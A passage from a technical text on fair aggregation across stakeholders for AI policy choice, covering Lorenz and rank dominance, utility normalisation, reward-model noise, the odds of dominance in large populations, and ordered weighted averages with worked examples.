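Rank dominance survives applying any φ to everyone's utility, but Lorenz dominance may not, as squaring the utilities showed. Lorenz dominance does survive replacing each ui with α + β·ui, because each running total Lk becomes kα + β·Lk, which keeps the order of any two policies at every k. An ordered weighted average (OWA) becomes α plus β times its old value, since its weights add up to one.

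Sorting utilities requires comparable levels, not just comparable differences. If an analyst adds 10 to stakeholder 2's utilities under every policy, all the policies' totals rise by 10 and their order stays the same, but stakeholder 2 may move from worst-off to best-off. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that when only differences are comparable, a complete ranking must go by total utility if it satisfies anonymity and Pareto dominance and compares any two options using only people's utilities under those two.

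D'Aspremont and Gevers showed that a shared zero point is equivalent to no comparability at all if the zero is arbitrary and each person keeps their own unit. The allowed steps include multiplying stakeholder i's utilities by bi, adding 1 to everyone's, and then multiplying i's by ci. Together, these steps turn ui into ci + ci·bi·ui, which can move each person's zero by a different amount.

Even comparable levels and differences do not show whether people are poor or rich in absolute terms. In Roberts's two-person example, a rule judges (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally good. By rescaling, it must also judge them equal to (9, 12) and (6, 18), so it cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. An OWA with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, for example, gives all four vectors a score of 10. Using an absolute threshold, such as the utility of 5 that a household needs to run its medical equipment,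 requires the fixed norm in the last row.

### Halving one stakeholder's utilities

Suppose the analyst halves stakeholder 2's utilities under every policy in the example. Stakeholder 2 still ranks the policies E, B, C, D, A, and all five are still Pareto-efficient, but the comparisons of sorted utilities change.

| Policy | Utilities | Sorted utilities | Running totals | Policies that Lorenz-dominate it |
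|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 1, 6, 3 | 1, 3, 6, 9 | 1, 4, 10, 19 | none |
| B | 3, 4, 2, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 5, 9, 14 | C |
| C | 4, 2, 5, 5 | 2, 4, 5, 5 | 2, 6, 11, 16 | none |
| D | 6, 1.5, 3, 6 | 1.5, 3, 6, 6 | 1.5, 4.5, 10.5, 16.5 | none |
| E | 1, 5, 1, 10 | 1, 1, 5, 10 | 1, 2, 7, 17 | A |

A no longer rank-dominates B, because A's lowest utility is now 1 and B's is 2. The Lorenz-efficient set changes from {A, C, E} to {A, C, D}. E drops out because its total, which had kept it in the set, falls from 22 to 17, below A's 19. C no longer Lorenz-dominates D, because the halving lowers C's total by 2 and D's by only 1.5, so D now has the higher total.

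### What people's choices reveal about their utilities

The analyst could not tell from stakeholder 2's choices which of the two versions is right. The standard way to measure a person's utilities uses gambles. The analyst gives the person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. If the person is indifferent between a third option and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best option and a 60% chance of the worst, the third option gets 0.4. Gambles like this determine every other utility, but the 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, so α + β·u describes the same preferences as u. Alamdari and colleagues make the same point about reward functions inferred from behaviour. Doubling one person's rewards leaves that person's best policy unchanged, but it can change which policy has the highest total.

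Reward models for language models put everyone's utility on one scale only by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually ask people which of two responses is better and fit a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing a response depends on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of choosing the better response, whoever is choosing. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that once a model must also estimate the noise, multiplying rewards and noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish a person with a lot at stake who chooses erratically from a person with little at stake who chooses steadily.

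Some models let the noise differ between people. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates the noise jointly with the reward, as a function of each person's characteristics, and treats it as a measure of the person's rationality. The same estimate could instead reflect how much the person cares, and we cannot tell which from choices alone.

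Pooling everyone's choices into one model hides the problem and introduces a bias. Suppose 70% of users prefer one response by 1 unit, and the other 30% prefer the alternative by 10 units. Average utility is 2.3 units higher for the alternative. But the first group chooses its favourite 73% of the time and the second group almost always chooses the alternative, so the first response wins about 51% of comparisons and a pooled model ranks it higher. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) analyses cases like this and shows that, for linear utilities and normally distributed data, the pooled model weights people by how variable their choices are, so those with the strongest preferences count least.

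Their own estimator recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In a test on simulated users, it cut disagreement with the population's preferences from 12% to 8%. However, sorting needs each person's utility, so an average isn't enough. The comparison between people also comes from assuming that everyone has the same noise and that one option has a utility of zero for everyone.

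Asking each person more than one question helps within such a model. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The first Lorenz-dominates the second, but asking each person a single question yields an even split, as it would if everyone were indifferent. They report that, under mild structural conditions, two questions per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population, so a developer could optimise any welfare function. The unit of utility still depends on the assumed noise.

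Ratings have the same difficulty. *PEBS* (2026) notes that some annotators compress a scale of 0 to 100, some stretch it, and some start from a different baseline, and it calibrates each rater separately. Calibration makes the ratings easier to pool, but it may remove real differences between people who are doing well and people who are doing badly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* adds two anchor questions, each asking whether a response clears a fixed threshold, which together determine the level and spread of the reward. People's scales would match if their models used the same two anchors and the anchors meant the same to everyone.

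*ResponseRank* (2025) points out that learned utilities can be meaningfully compared only between items that the training comparisons connect. If annotators compare coding answers with each other and essays with each other, but never an essay with a coding answer, the model has no basis for ranking one against the other. The same problem arises between two people's separate reward models, because each person judges only on their own behalf. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says it is an open question when people's differing rewards can be identified from sparse and conflicting comparisons. For now, comparing reward models across people requires an assumption that the feedback does not test.

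### Three ways to normalise

An analyst can also choose a scale by convention. The results for the five policies depend heavily on which one.

| Scale | Lorenz-efficient policies |
|---|---|
| Original utilities | A, C, E |
| Stakeholder 2's utilities halved | A, C, D |
| Each person's utilities stretched to run from 0 to 1 | A, C, D, E |
| Each person's utilities given a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 | A, C, D |
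| Gains and losses measured from B | B, E |

Alamdari and colleagues describe the first method, which subtracts a person's lowest utility across all policies from each of their utilities and divides by their range. Halving stakeholder 2's utilities then has no effect. The method is simple and looks fair, but it gives a household that could lose its television the same range as one that could lose its ventilator. The result also depends on which policies are available. If the analyst drops E and rescales the utilities, C Lorenz-dominates D, which it did not before, although nobody's view of C or D has changed.

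Alamdari and colleagues prefer to replace a person's utility from a policy with the share of all possible policies that the person likes less than that one. They tested this in a simulation where a system can inspect at most one of five warehouses at a time, and each person cares about some of the warehouses. They multiplied each person's penalties for incidents by a random factor. With five people who each cared about one warehouse, maximising total reward produced a Gini index of 0.44, maximising the lowest reward produced 0.29, and rules based on shares produced about 0.02. But they calculated the index from rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which treats the random factors as meaningless. If the factors reflected real differences in what people stood to lose, it would be appropriate for a rule to respond to them.

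Equalising variance uses all of a person's utilities, so one extreme policy matters less than it does when only the lowest and highest count. It also gives people less reason to exaggerate by rating every policy as perfect or terrible, because doing so raises their variance and shrinks their scale. But the analyst must decide how much weight each policy gets in the variance. The table weights the five policies equally, and A dominates E only because A's total is about 0.001 higher.

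*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses a related method. It represents each stakeholder's preferences by a list of weights on the features of an outcome, scales each list to a Euclidean length of one, and averages the lists. It acknowledges that averaging requires a common normalisation, and mentions making each list add up to one as an alternative. The choice changes the size of some stakeholders' weights relative to others'. With two features, a stakeholder who cares about both equally has weights of (0.71, 0.71) if lists are scaled to length one and (0.5, 0.5) if they are scaled to add up to one, while a stakeholder who cares about only one feature has (1, 0) either way.

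Both stretching and equalising variance have a more serious fault in that they discard levels. Someone who fares badly under every policy gets the same range, or the same average, as someone who fares well under all of them. The person ranked worst off is then whoever gets least of what they could have had, and that may be a wealthy person whose favourite policy lost.

People can often agree on a baseline for measuring gains, such as how operators run the grid today, and measuring from it makes losses visible. But this ignores how well off people were to begin with. If B is the baseline, E Lorenz-dominates A, C and D, even though it leaves stakeholders 1 and 3 with a utility of only 1 each, because they lose only 2 and 1 relative to B. A baseline fixes only the zero point, so the analyst still needs a common unit. Without one, the analyst can rank policies by the product of everyone's gains,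 as long as all the gains are positive, because doubling one person's gains doubles the product for every policy and leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Using a physical quantity

A fourth method measures something outside people's preferences, such as each person's yearly probability of serious harm from the system, with a minus sign so that higher is better. Zero means no risk, and one in a million is the same amount of risk for everyone. Roberts describes the strongest kind of comparability as ranking outcomes against an independent "yardstick", and a physical quantity can serve as one.

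This method suits a safety specification because the world model already predicts physical effects and the verifier already works with probabilities. Adding a policy to the list does not change the scale, and nobody can stretch it by exaggerating their preferences. A regulator can also set an absolute limit, such as a maximum risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for each person.

The running totals are also easy to interpret, since Lk is minus the expected number of people harmed each year among the k most exposed. Suppose one policy exposes each of a million people to a risk of 1 in 100,000, and another exposes a thousand of them to a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the rest to none. The first policy would harm ten people a year on average and the second would harm one, but the most exposed person is a hundred times safer under the first, so neither policy Lorenz-dominates the other.

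An extra 1% risk could matter more to someone who already faces a 10% risk than to someone who faces none. Lorenz dominance allows for this, because if one policy dominates another, it still does after we apply the same increasing, concave function to everyone's utility. Dominance may no longer hold if people instead care most about removing the last bit of risk.

Risk of serious harm leaves out everything else that people care about, including the system's benefits, minor harms, privacy and whether they agreed to the risk. The analyst must also decide which harms count as serious and whether losing a limb counts the same as dying. If the analyst counts each person's total risk, including risk that the system didn't cause, the oldest and sickest people rank lowest under every policy, but counting only the risk that the system adds can place someone already in great danger among the best-off.

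These omissions are easier to accept in a specification that sets limits than in one that tries to define the best policy. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that combined preferences may not reflect people's welfare or what is acceptable. They argue that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their roles and that stakeholders negotiate. People who disagree about most other things could still agree to limit serious harm.

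### When people disagree about the scale

Several experts may give different answers about how one stakeholder's situation compares with another's. *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Roberts, 1996) studies how to merge such judgements into a single set. If the judgements contain only information about levels and differences, any method that meets mild requirements must adopt one expert's judgements and ignore the rest. If they also have a meaningful zero, the method can combine them by multiplying the experts' figures, each raised to a fixed power. This is another advantage of a quantity such as risk, which has a natural zero.

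An alternative is to keep only the conclusions that hold on every plausible scale. Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, shows that rough comparisons are enough for a partial ranking. One of his rankings places one change above another if the first has at least as large a total gain under every utility function that fits the comparisons people can make.

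The same approach works with running totals. Suppose the analyst knows only that the right multiplier for stakeholder 2's utilities lies between 0.5 and 1. C dominates D only at exactly 1, D dominates B only from two-thirds up, and A dominates E only up to 0.75. C dominates B throughout the range, so the analyst can remove B without choosing an exact multiplier, but must keep the other four policies.

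## How many policies are left after sorting

Of the five policies in the running example, Pareto dominance removed none, rank dominance removed one and Lorenz dominance removed two. The example has only four stakeholders, too few to show how the tests perform with thousands or millions. A better measure is the chance that one of two random policies dominates the other. For rank dominance, this chance has an exact formula.

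### Two random policies

Suppose all 2n utilities, n under policy x and n under policy y, are independent draws from one continuous distribution. If we list them from highest to lowest and label each with its policy, X or Y, every arrangement of n Xs and n Ys is equally likely. Policy x rank-dominates y exactly when, at every point down the list, there have been at least as many Xs as Ys, because then at least as many stakeholders are above any given threshold under x as under y.

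The ballot theorem, a nineteenth-century result about vote counts, gives the chance that one candidate never falls behind another. The proof counts the arrangements of n Xs and n Ys that fail, meaning those in which the Ys take the lead at some point. Up to the first letter that puts the Ys ahead, such an arrangement has one more Y than X, so the rest has one more X than Y. Swapping X and Y in the rest gives it one more Y than X too, so the new arrangement has n + 1 Ys and n − 1 Xs.

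Every arrangement of n + 1 Ys and n − 1 Xs comes from exactly one failing arrangement, because the Ys must take the lead at some point and the same swap undoes the change. There are therefore C(2n, n + 1) failing arrangements, the number of ways to choose places for the n + 1 Ys. This is n/(n + 1) of all C(2n, n) arrangements, so the chance that x rank-dominates y is 1/(n + 1).

| Stakeholders (n) | Chance that x Pareto-dominates y | Chance that x rank-dominates y | Chance that neither rank-dominates | Average number of rank-dominators among a thousand rivals |
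|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25% | 20% | 60% | 200 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 82% | 91 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^-31 | 0.99% | 98% | 10 |

The formula holds whatever the shape of the distribution. It also matches the chance of Pareto dominance in the earlier model where a general quality accounts for half the variation in everyone's utilities, but sorting gives the same chance even when people have no shared interests.

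Lorenz dominance holds whenever rank dominance does, and sometimes when it does not. For two stakeholders, policy x rank-dominates policy y with probability 1/3. In another 1/6 of cases, y has both the lowest and the highest of the four utilities, and x Lorenz-dominates y if x has the higher total. If the utility distribution is symmetric, x has the higher total in half of these cases, so x Lorenz-dominates y with probability 5/12, compared with 1/4 for Pareto dominance.

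The chance of rank dominance falls slowly as n grows, but with a million stakeholders it is only one in a million. A shortlist of a thousand policies has 499,500 pairs, and rank dominance could order about one of them. On these figures alone, sorting would be of little use for policies that affect whole countries.

### Whether the curves cross

The model overstates how hard it is to order policies for large populations, because it gives both policies the same distribution of utilities. The quantile curve of a distribution shows, for each fraction p between 0 and 1, the utility that a fraction p of people do not exceed. If n is large, a sorted utility vector plotted against position lies very close to this curve. Two policies with the same curve therefore have nearly identical sorted vectors, and which one is higher at each position is random. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 10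 and there are a million stakeholders, the medians under the two policies typically differ by less than 0.01. When rank dominance fails to order two policies in this model, it therefore makes almost no difference which one is chosen.

Now suppose the policies have different curves, with utilities spread evenly from 1 to 11 under policy x and from 0 to 10 under policy y, again with independent draws. Each stakeholder has about a 60% chance of doing better under x, so the chance that all of them do is about 3 × 10^-23 with 100 stakeholders and 10^-225 with 1,000. Rank dominance, however, becomes more likely as n grows, because x's curve is one unit above y's everywhere and the random error in each sorted vector shrinks. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies that x rank-dominates y with probability above 98% at n = 1,000.

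If the two curves cross, the same shrinking error makes rank dominance almost impossible at large n, but Lorenz dominance may still order the policies. Suppose utilities run evenly from 2 to 9 under one policy and from 0 to 10 under another. The first curve is higher for the worst-off two-thirds of people and lower for the rest. Because the first policy has the higher average, 5.5 against 5, its running totals are higher at every point, and it Lorenz-dominates the second once n is large.

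Neither test is reliable if the gap between the curves closes at the bottom. Suppose utilities follow exponential distributions, with a mean of 1.1 under one policy and 1 under another. The first policy's curve is higher everywhere except at the very bottom, where the two meet. But its worst-off stakeholder does better than the other policy's only 52% of the time, no matter how many stakeholders there are.

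The number of policies left therefore depends mostly on how many ways the curves can differ. If every policy spreads utility evenly between some minimum and some maximum, one policy Lorenz-dominates another in a large population when it has a higher minimum and a higher average. Comparing two policies then takes only these two numbers, however large the population is. If the minimum and the average vary independently from policy to policy, the average number of undominated policies out of m is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, or about 7 out of a thousand and 21 out of a billion. Without sorting, if the utilities of 100 stakeholders varied independently, almost certainly none of the billion policies would be dominated.

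Real distributions can differ in more than two ways. One policy might do better at the very bottom, another for the next tenth of the population and a third in the middle. If d independent features of the curve matter, and a policy must be ahead on all of them to dominate another, it does so with probability 2^-d. Dominance therefore becomes exponentially less likely as the number of features grows, just as it did with the number of people before sorting.

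### Dividing a fixed total

When policies only divide a fixed amount, such as a limited supply of electricity, neither Pareto dominance nor rank dominance can order two different sorted vectors, since a policy that dominates in either sense has a higher total. With two stakeholders, Lorenz dominance can still order them, and it always ranks the more equal division higher. With three, it cannot always do so. For example, (1, 4, 5) has running totals of 1, 5 and 10, and (2, 2, 6) has 2, 4 and 10, so neither vector's running totals are at least as high as the other's throughout.

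Cunden, Facchi and colleagues (2021) proved, in *Generic aspects of the resource theory of quantum coherence*, that if every division of a fixed total among n places is equally likely, the chance that one random division Lorenz-dominates another tends to zero as n grows. They were studying whether certain operations can turn one quantum state into another, which depends on which of two lists of probabilities, each adding up to one, majorizes the other. This is the same comparison as Lorenz dominance between divisions of a fixed total.

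Their explanation starts at the bottom of the sorted lists. When n is large, the smallest share and the steps between successive low shares behave like independent exponential draws. The gap between the two policies at position k is therefore a random walk, the sum of k independent random differences. The gap between their running totals is the sum of the walk's positions so far, and one policy dominates only if that sum never changes sign.

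Each running total is equally likely to favour either policy, but the n comparisons are far from independent. Lk and L(k+1) share all but one of their terms, so a policy that has built up a lead tends to keep it. The chance of winning every comparison is therefore much higher than it would be if they were independent, which is around 2^-n. According to a theorem of Dembo, Ding and Gao, the chance that such a sum stays on one side of zero for q steps shrinks like q^(-1/4), so it halves when the number of steps grows sixteenfold.

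Cunden and colleagues estimated how the chance of dominance over all n positions falls with n by simulating a million pairs at each power of two from 2 to 1,024. The chance fell roughly as n^-0.405. Doubling the population therefore cuts it by about a quarter, whereas 2^-n halves with each added stakeholder. Applying that rate from the exact value of 1/2 at two stakeholders gives a chance of roughly 4% at 1,024 and 0.25% at a million.

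The proved rate is much weaker. In *Entangled States Are Typically Incomparable*, Jain, Kwan and Michelen (2024) showed that the chance is at most a constant times (n/log n)^(-1/16). The exponent is -1/16 because they applied the q^(-1/4) law to only about the lowest (n/log n)^(1/4) positions, where the approximation by a random walk is accurate. The theorem shows that the chance falls at least as fast as some power of n, up to the logarithm. It gives no usable figure for a real population, because the constant is unspecified and the expression is still about one half at n = 1,000,000.

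The argument about the lowest positions also applies when the totals differ, as with two policies whose utilities are independent exponential draws, so the chance of Lorenz dominance tends to zero there too. The random-walk picture suggests that this chance falls at a rate of about n^(-1/4), since the constraint now operates only at the lowest positions. This is slower than the 1/(n + 1) rate for rank dominance.

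Other distributions give the same limit. Jain and colleagues proved a conjecture that Michael Nielsen made in 1999 about lists that come from random matrices and whose entries tend to keep apart from one another. Their proof scores each list by the sum of its entries raised to a power, using several widely spaced powers. If one list majorizes another, it must have the higher score for every power. Higher powers depend almost entirely on the few largest entries, so the scores vary almost independently. With ℓ powers, the chance that a given list has the higher score for all of them is about 2^-ℓ, and ℓ can be as large as one likes. For policies, this means that welfare functions that respond to different parts of the distribution rank two policies almost independently. The proof gives no rate of convergence.

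A similar question about partitions arose earlier in pure mathematics. A partition is a way to write a whole number as a sum of positive whole numbers, such as 5 = 3 + 1 + 1. In 1979 Ian Macdonald asked whether two random partitions of the same large number are almost never comparable by majorization. Pittel proved in 1999 that they almost never are, and the 2021 paper adapted his argument to divisions of a continuous total.

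Sorting improves the odds here as well. Suppose an analyst adds up utilities in a fixed order of stakeholders, such as by seniority, instead of from the worst-off upwards. Cunden and colleagues proved in 2024 that, when two policies have equal totals, a given one is ahead on every running total with probability exactly 1/n, for any continuous distribution that treats the places alike. The differences between the two policies, place by place, add up to zero. If these differences are arranged in a circle and added up from any of the n places, only one starting place, just after the sum's lowest point, keeps the running sum from going below zero. All n starting places are equally likely, so the probability is 1/n. At n = 1,000 that is 0.1%, compared with about 4% after sorting.

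### How close the undecided pairs are

A pair of policies that fails the test may fail it only narrowly. Cunden and colleagues compared random divisions of a fixed total into 32 parts and counted the positions at which one division's running total was ahead of the other's. The share of such positions closely followed the arcsine law, under which a lead at nearly all positions or nearly none is more likely than an even split. By that law, one policy is ahead on at least 90% of the running totals in about two pairs out of five.

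Small changes are usually enough to decide such cases. The 2024 paper considers two random divisions of the same total, x and y. Suppose everyone gives up the same small fraction ε of what they have under x, and that amount is redistributed in whatever way most helps x Lorenz-dominate y. Cunden and colleagues proved that, for any fixed ε, the chance that this can make x dominate y tends to one as n grows. This is because the sum of the k largest entries gets close to its average for every k, so the two policies' sums differ by only a small percentage. Convergence is slow, since the proof seems to allow ε to shrink only as some power of 1/log n, and log n is only about 14 when n is a million.

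The result also holds with x and y exchanged, because both are random divisions of the same kind. A small change to y would make it dominate x. Policies like these are nearly tied, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over the other.

How close the two policies are to tied depends on which part of the sorted list matters. They do not converge in relative terms when compared by their generalized Lorenz totals, the sums of their smallest entries. Cunden and colleagues simulated half a million pairs for each number of stakeholders, n, and found that the worst ratio between these sums kept a wide spread as n grew. In large populations, the worst-off stakeholder under one policy has at least twice as much as the worst-off under the other in two pairs out of three. The amounts are tiny, because the lowest of n random shares averages 1/n of an equal share. With a thousand households, for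 example, the test would compare a household that receives a thousandth of an equal share with one that receives two thousandths.

An analyst might treat such differences as ties by letting a policy fall slightly behind on some running totals and still count as at least as good. The allowance should be an amount of utility, not a percentage, because even a tiny difference at the bottom of the list can be a large percentage. It also has to reflect what the utilities mean. If a thousandth of an equal share keeps one lamp lit and two thousandths also runs a medical device, the analyst should not ignore the gap. With an allowance, policy x can also tie with y, and y with z, while x is clearly worse than z.

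### Policies made of many small choices

Random draws are a poor model of an AI system's options because those options come from choices the system makes step by step. Perny and colleagues give two constructions, each with only two stakeholders, in which Lorenz dominance has opposite effects.

In one example, the system passes through N states and at each one rewards either stakeholder 1 or stakeholder 2. The rewards are successive powers of two, so every sequence of choices divides the same total, 2^N − 1, in a different way. All 2^N divisions are Pareto-efficient, because more for one stakeholder always means less for the other. Lorenz dominance removes all but the two most equal divisions. With ten states, it leaves two of the 1,024 policies, with total rewards of (511, 512) and (512, 511), which differ only in which stakeholder gets more.

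In the other construction, stakeholder 2 starts far ahead, and each unit the system gives to stakeholder 1 takes two units from stakeholder 2. The possible utilities are (x, 3·2^N − 2x), for x from 0 to 2^(N−1) − 1. The running totals are x and 3·2^N − x, so a higher minimum always comes with a lower total, and all 2^(N−1) policies are Lorenz-efficient. With ten states there are 512 such policies, from (0, 3072) to (511, 2050).

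The constructions differ in how much the better-off stakeholder loses for each unit the worse-off one gains. If the loss is one unit, Lorenz dominance always ranks making the transfer above not making it. If the loss is two units, it ranks neither option above the other. An operator who could shift electricity between neighbouring districts without loss would be near the first case. An operator who had to send it to a remote village over a line that wasted half of it would be in the second, and Lorenz dominance would not rule out any delivery, from nothing to the largest possible.

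A small set of policies can approximate a long list of efficient ones. Perny and colleagues work with coverings, which are sets of policies in which every efficient policy has a near equivalent. A policy covers another to within ε if its running totals, multiplied by 1 + ε, are at least as high as the other's. In the construction with 512 Lorenz-efficient policies, the single policy (511, 2050) covers all of them to within 20%, and adding (256, 2560) covers them to within 10%. The known guarantee that small coverings exist assumes a fixed number of stakeholders, and its bound on their size is a number raised to the power n. The guarantee is therefore of little use when each of many stakeholders has a separate position in the list.

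### Transport lines for Xi'an and Amsterdam

Michailidis and colleagues counted the policies left in a planning problem based on real cities. Their method, Lorenz Conditioned Networks, adapts the earlier Pareto Conditioned Networks. Both train a single neural network that can carry out many policies. The network receives the current state, a number of steps to take, and a target, which is the utility each group should end up with. It returns a probability for each action, so changing the target changes the policy.

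Training repeats three operations:

1. The program picks a stored run at random from those that no other stored run dominates. It raises that run's utilities by a random amount, up to one standard deviation of the undominated runs, and has the network aim for the result. It stores the new run with the utilities that the network actually achieved.
2. When a better run arrives and the store is full, the program discards the run furthest from its nearest undominated run. To keep the store varied, it adds a penalty to the distance of any run that is too similar to others and then doubles it.
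3. The network learns to imitate the stored runs. Given a state and the utilities that a run went on to achieve, it has to predict the action taken in that run.

Pareto Conditioned Networks use Pareto dominance to decide which runs are undominated, while the new method uses Lorenz dominance. Two variants measure every run's distance from one fixed point instead of from the nearest undominated run. For that point, LCN-Redist uses the highest total divided equally, as described earlier, and LCN-Mean uses the average of the undominated runs.

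Michailidis and colleagues tested λ-Lorenz dominance on the problem of planning a transport line, where each group's utility is the share of its travel demand that the line satisfies. The planner builds the line by moving from square to square on a map, in any of eight directions. The map of Xi'an has 841 squares of one square kilometre, and a line there takes 20 steps. Travel demand in Xi'an comes from the movements of 25 million mobile phones over a month. Amsterdam has 1,645 smaller squares and lines of 10 steps. No phone data were available there, so they estimated demand from a formula based on distance and how often people visit places. They used between two and ten groups, trained every method for at most 30,000 steps, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

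For Xi'an, Michailidis and colleagues found that the Pareto method ended with fewer than 10 undominated policies for up to three groups and more than 60 for ten groups. The basic Lorenz method and LCN-Mean stayed below 10 throughout. LCN-Redist kept few policies for up to six groups, but with more groups its set grew nearly as large as the Pareto set. They attribute this growth to LCN-Redist's filter, which keeps more varied runs when there are many groups. They recommend LCN-Redist to planners who want a wide choice of fair lines, and LCN-Mean to planners with many groups who want a short list.

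The smaller sets did not lead to worse planning when there were many groups. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a set of policies dominates. It rewards variety, which should favour the Pareto method, but the basic Lorenz method overtook the Pareto method above four groups, and the Pareto method's hypervolume collapsed above seven. Michailidis and colleagues explain that undominated runs become harder for a network to imitate as their number grows. The Lorenz method also did better for every number of groups on their measure that combines total satisfaction with equality. A third method, which trains on weighted sums of the objectives, performed far worse than both, but its developers had run it for more than 200,000 steps on larger problems.

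These numbers count the policies that the networks learned, not the true set of undominated policies. They leave out any line that no network found, and a better-trained network might find lines that dominate some of those kept. The store was also small. Michailidis and colleagues chose its size from a range of 50 to 100 runs, so the Pareto method's count at ten groups may have been close to the store's limit. The real Pareto set could be much larger.

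The stakeholders were also groups, at most ten per experiment. Group averages can hide differences between members, and this sometimes reverses the ranking. Suppose there are two groups of two people. One line gives the members of the first group 0 and 10 and those of the second 5 and 5, so the group averages are (5, 5). Another gives 4 and 4 to the first group and 6 and 6 to the second, so the averages are (4, 6). The first line Lorenz-dominates the second on group averages. But the running totals for individuals, sorted from lowest to highest, are (0, 5, 10, 20) for the first line and (4, 8, 14, 20) for the second, so the second Lorenz-dominates the first.

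## Choosing the weights of an ordered weighted average

Lorenz dominance left three of the five policies in the running example, and in other problems it leaves hundreds. A system can follow only one, so someone has to choose among them. An ordered weighted average (OWA) does this by giving each policy a single score:

OWA(x) = w1·x(1) + w2·x(2) + ... + wn·x(n)

Here x(k) is the utility of the k-th worst-off stakeholder, and the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Each weight is attached to a position in this ranking, so w1 applies to whoever is worst off under a given policy.

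*On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking* (Yager, 1988) named OWAs and introduced them as a middle ground between requiring a decision to satisfy every criterion and requiring it to satisfy at least one. Putting all the weight on the worst-off stakeholder corresponds to requiring every criterion, and putting it all on the best-off corresponds to requiring at least one. The weights that matter most here never increase from the worst-off position to the best-off. Economists had already studied such weights in *Generalized gini inequality indices* (Weymark, 1981), and an OWA that uses them is a generalized Gini welfare function.

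### Weights that respect Lorenz dominance

Each sorted utility is the difference between two running totals, x(k) = Lk − L(k−1), with L0 = 0. After this substitution, each Lk appears twice in the score, once multiplied by wk and once by −w(k+1). Collecting the terms gives an identity that Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, use to design recommender systems:

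OWA(x) = (w1 − w2)·L1 + (w2 − w3)·L2 + ... + (wn − w(n+1))·Ln, with w(n+1) = 0

If the weights never increase, every multiplier in this sum is zero or more, so a policy whose running totals are all at least as high as another's scores at least as high. If the weights are strictly decreasing and the last one is positive, every multiplier is positive, so a policy that Lorenz-dominates another scores higher.

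Weights that increase at any position can contradict Lorenz dominance. Suppose w(k+1) is larger than wk, and two policies differ only by a small transfer t from position k + 1 to position k. The transfer raises Lk by t and changes no other running total, so the policy with the transfer Lorenz-dominates the other, but its score is lower by (w(k+1) − wk)·t. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, for example, (5, 5) scores 5 and (4, 6) scores 5.33, although (5, 5) Lorenz-dominates (4, 6). Non-increasing weights are therefore the only ones that never contradict Lorenz dominance.

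Since Lk/k is the mean utility of the k worst-off stakeholders, we can use the identity to write the score as a weighted average of n means, covering the worst-off person, the worst-off two, and so on up to everybody. The mean of the k worst-off gets a weight of k·(wk − w(k+1)), and these weights add up to one. Choosing the wk therefore amounts to choosing how much each mean counts.

### Special cases

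Several familiar rules are OWAs with non-increasing weights. The table gives the scores of the five policies under each.

| Rule | Weights for four stakeholders | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (1, 1, 1, 1)/4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Gini weights | (7, 5, 3, 1)/16 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 4.25 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| Bonferroni weights | (25, 13, 7, 3)/48 | 3.29 | 3.08 | 4.21 | 3.63 | 2.88 |
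| Mean of the worst-off half | (1, 1, 0, 0)/2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Minimum | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The average selects E and the other four rules select C. The last two rules give A and B the same score, even though A rank-dominates B, because they put no weight on the two positions where A is ahead. An analyst who uses them needs a tie-breaker.

The Gini weight at position k is (2(n − k) + 1)/n². With these weights, the score equals average utility multiplied by one minus the Gini index. Dividing the measure that Michailidis and colleagues used for transport lines by n gives the same score. The score is also the expected utility of the worse-off of two stakeholders picked at random, if the same person can be picked twice. Under C, both picks have a utility of 5 a quarter of the time, and otherwise the lower utility is 4, so the score is 4.25.

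The Gini index, like the ordinary Lorenz curve, ignores the size of the total. Do and Usunier point out that minimising the index does no harm when the total is constant, as when a recommender system divides a fixed amount of exposure between items. Their weights are proportional to n − k + 1, or (4, 3, 2, 1) for four stakeholders. These weights rank policies the same way as the Gini weights when the totals are equal, but may rank them differently when the totals differ.

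Bonferroni weights, named after another inequality index, make the score the average of n means, where the kth mean is taken over the k lowest utilities. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2019) mentions the Gini and Bonferroni weights as special cases of the generalized Gini welfare function. *Using the zeta function to explain downside and upside inequality aversion* places both in a one-parameter family that approaches the average at one end and the minimum at the other. One such family gives the kth lowest utility a weight proportional to 1/k^p + ... + 1/n^p. Setting p = 0 gives (4, 3, 2, 1) when n = 4, p = 1 gives the Bonferroni weights, and raising p further moves the score towards the minimum.

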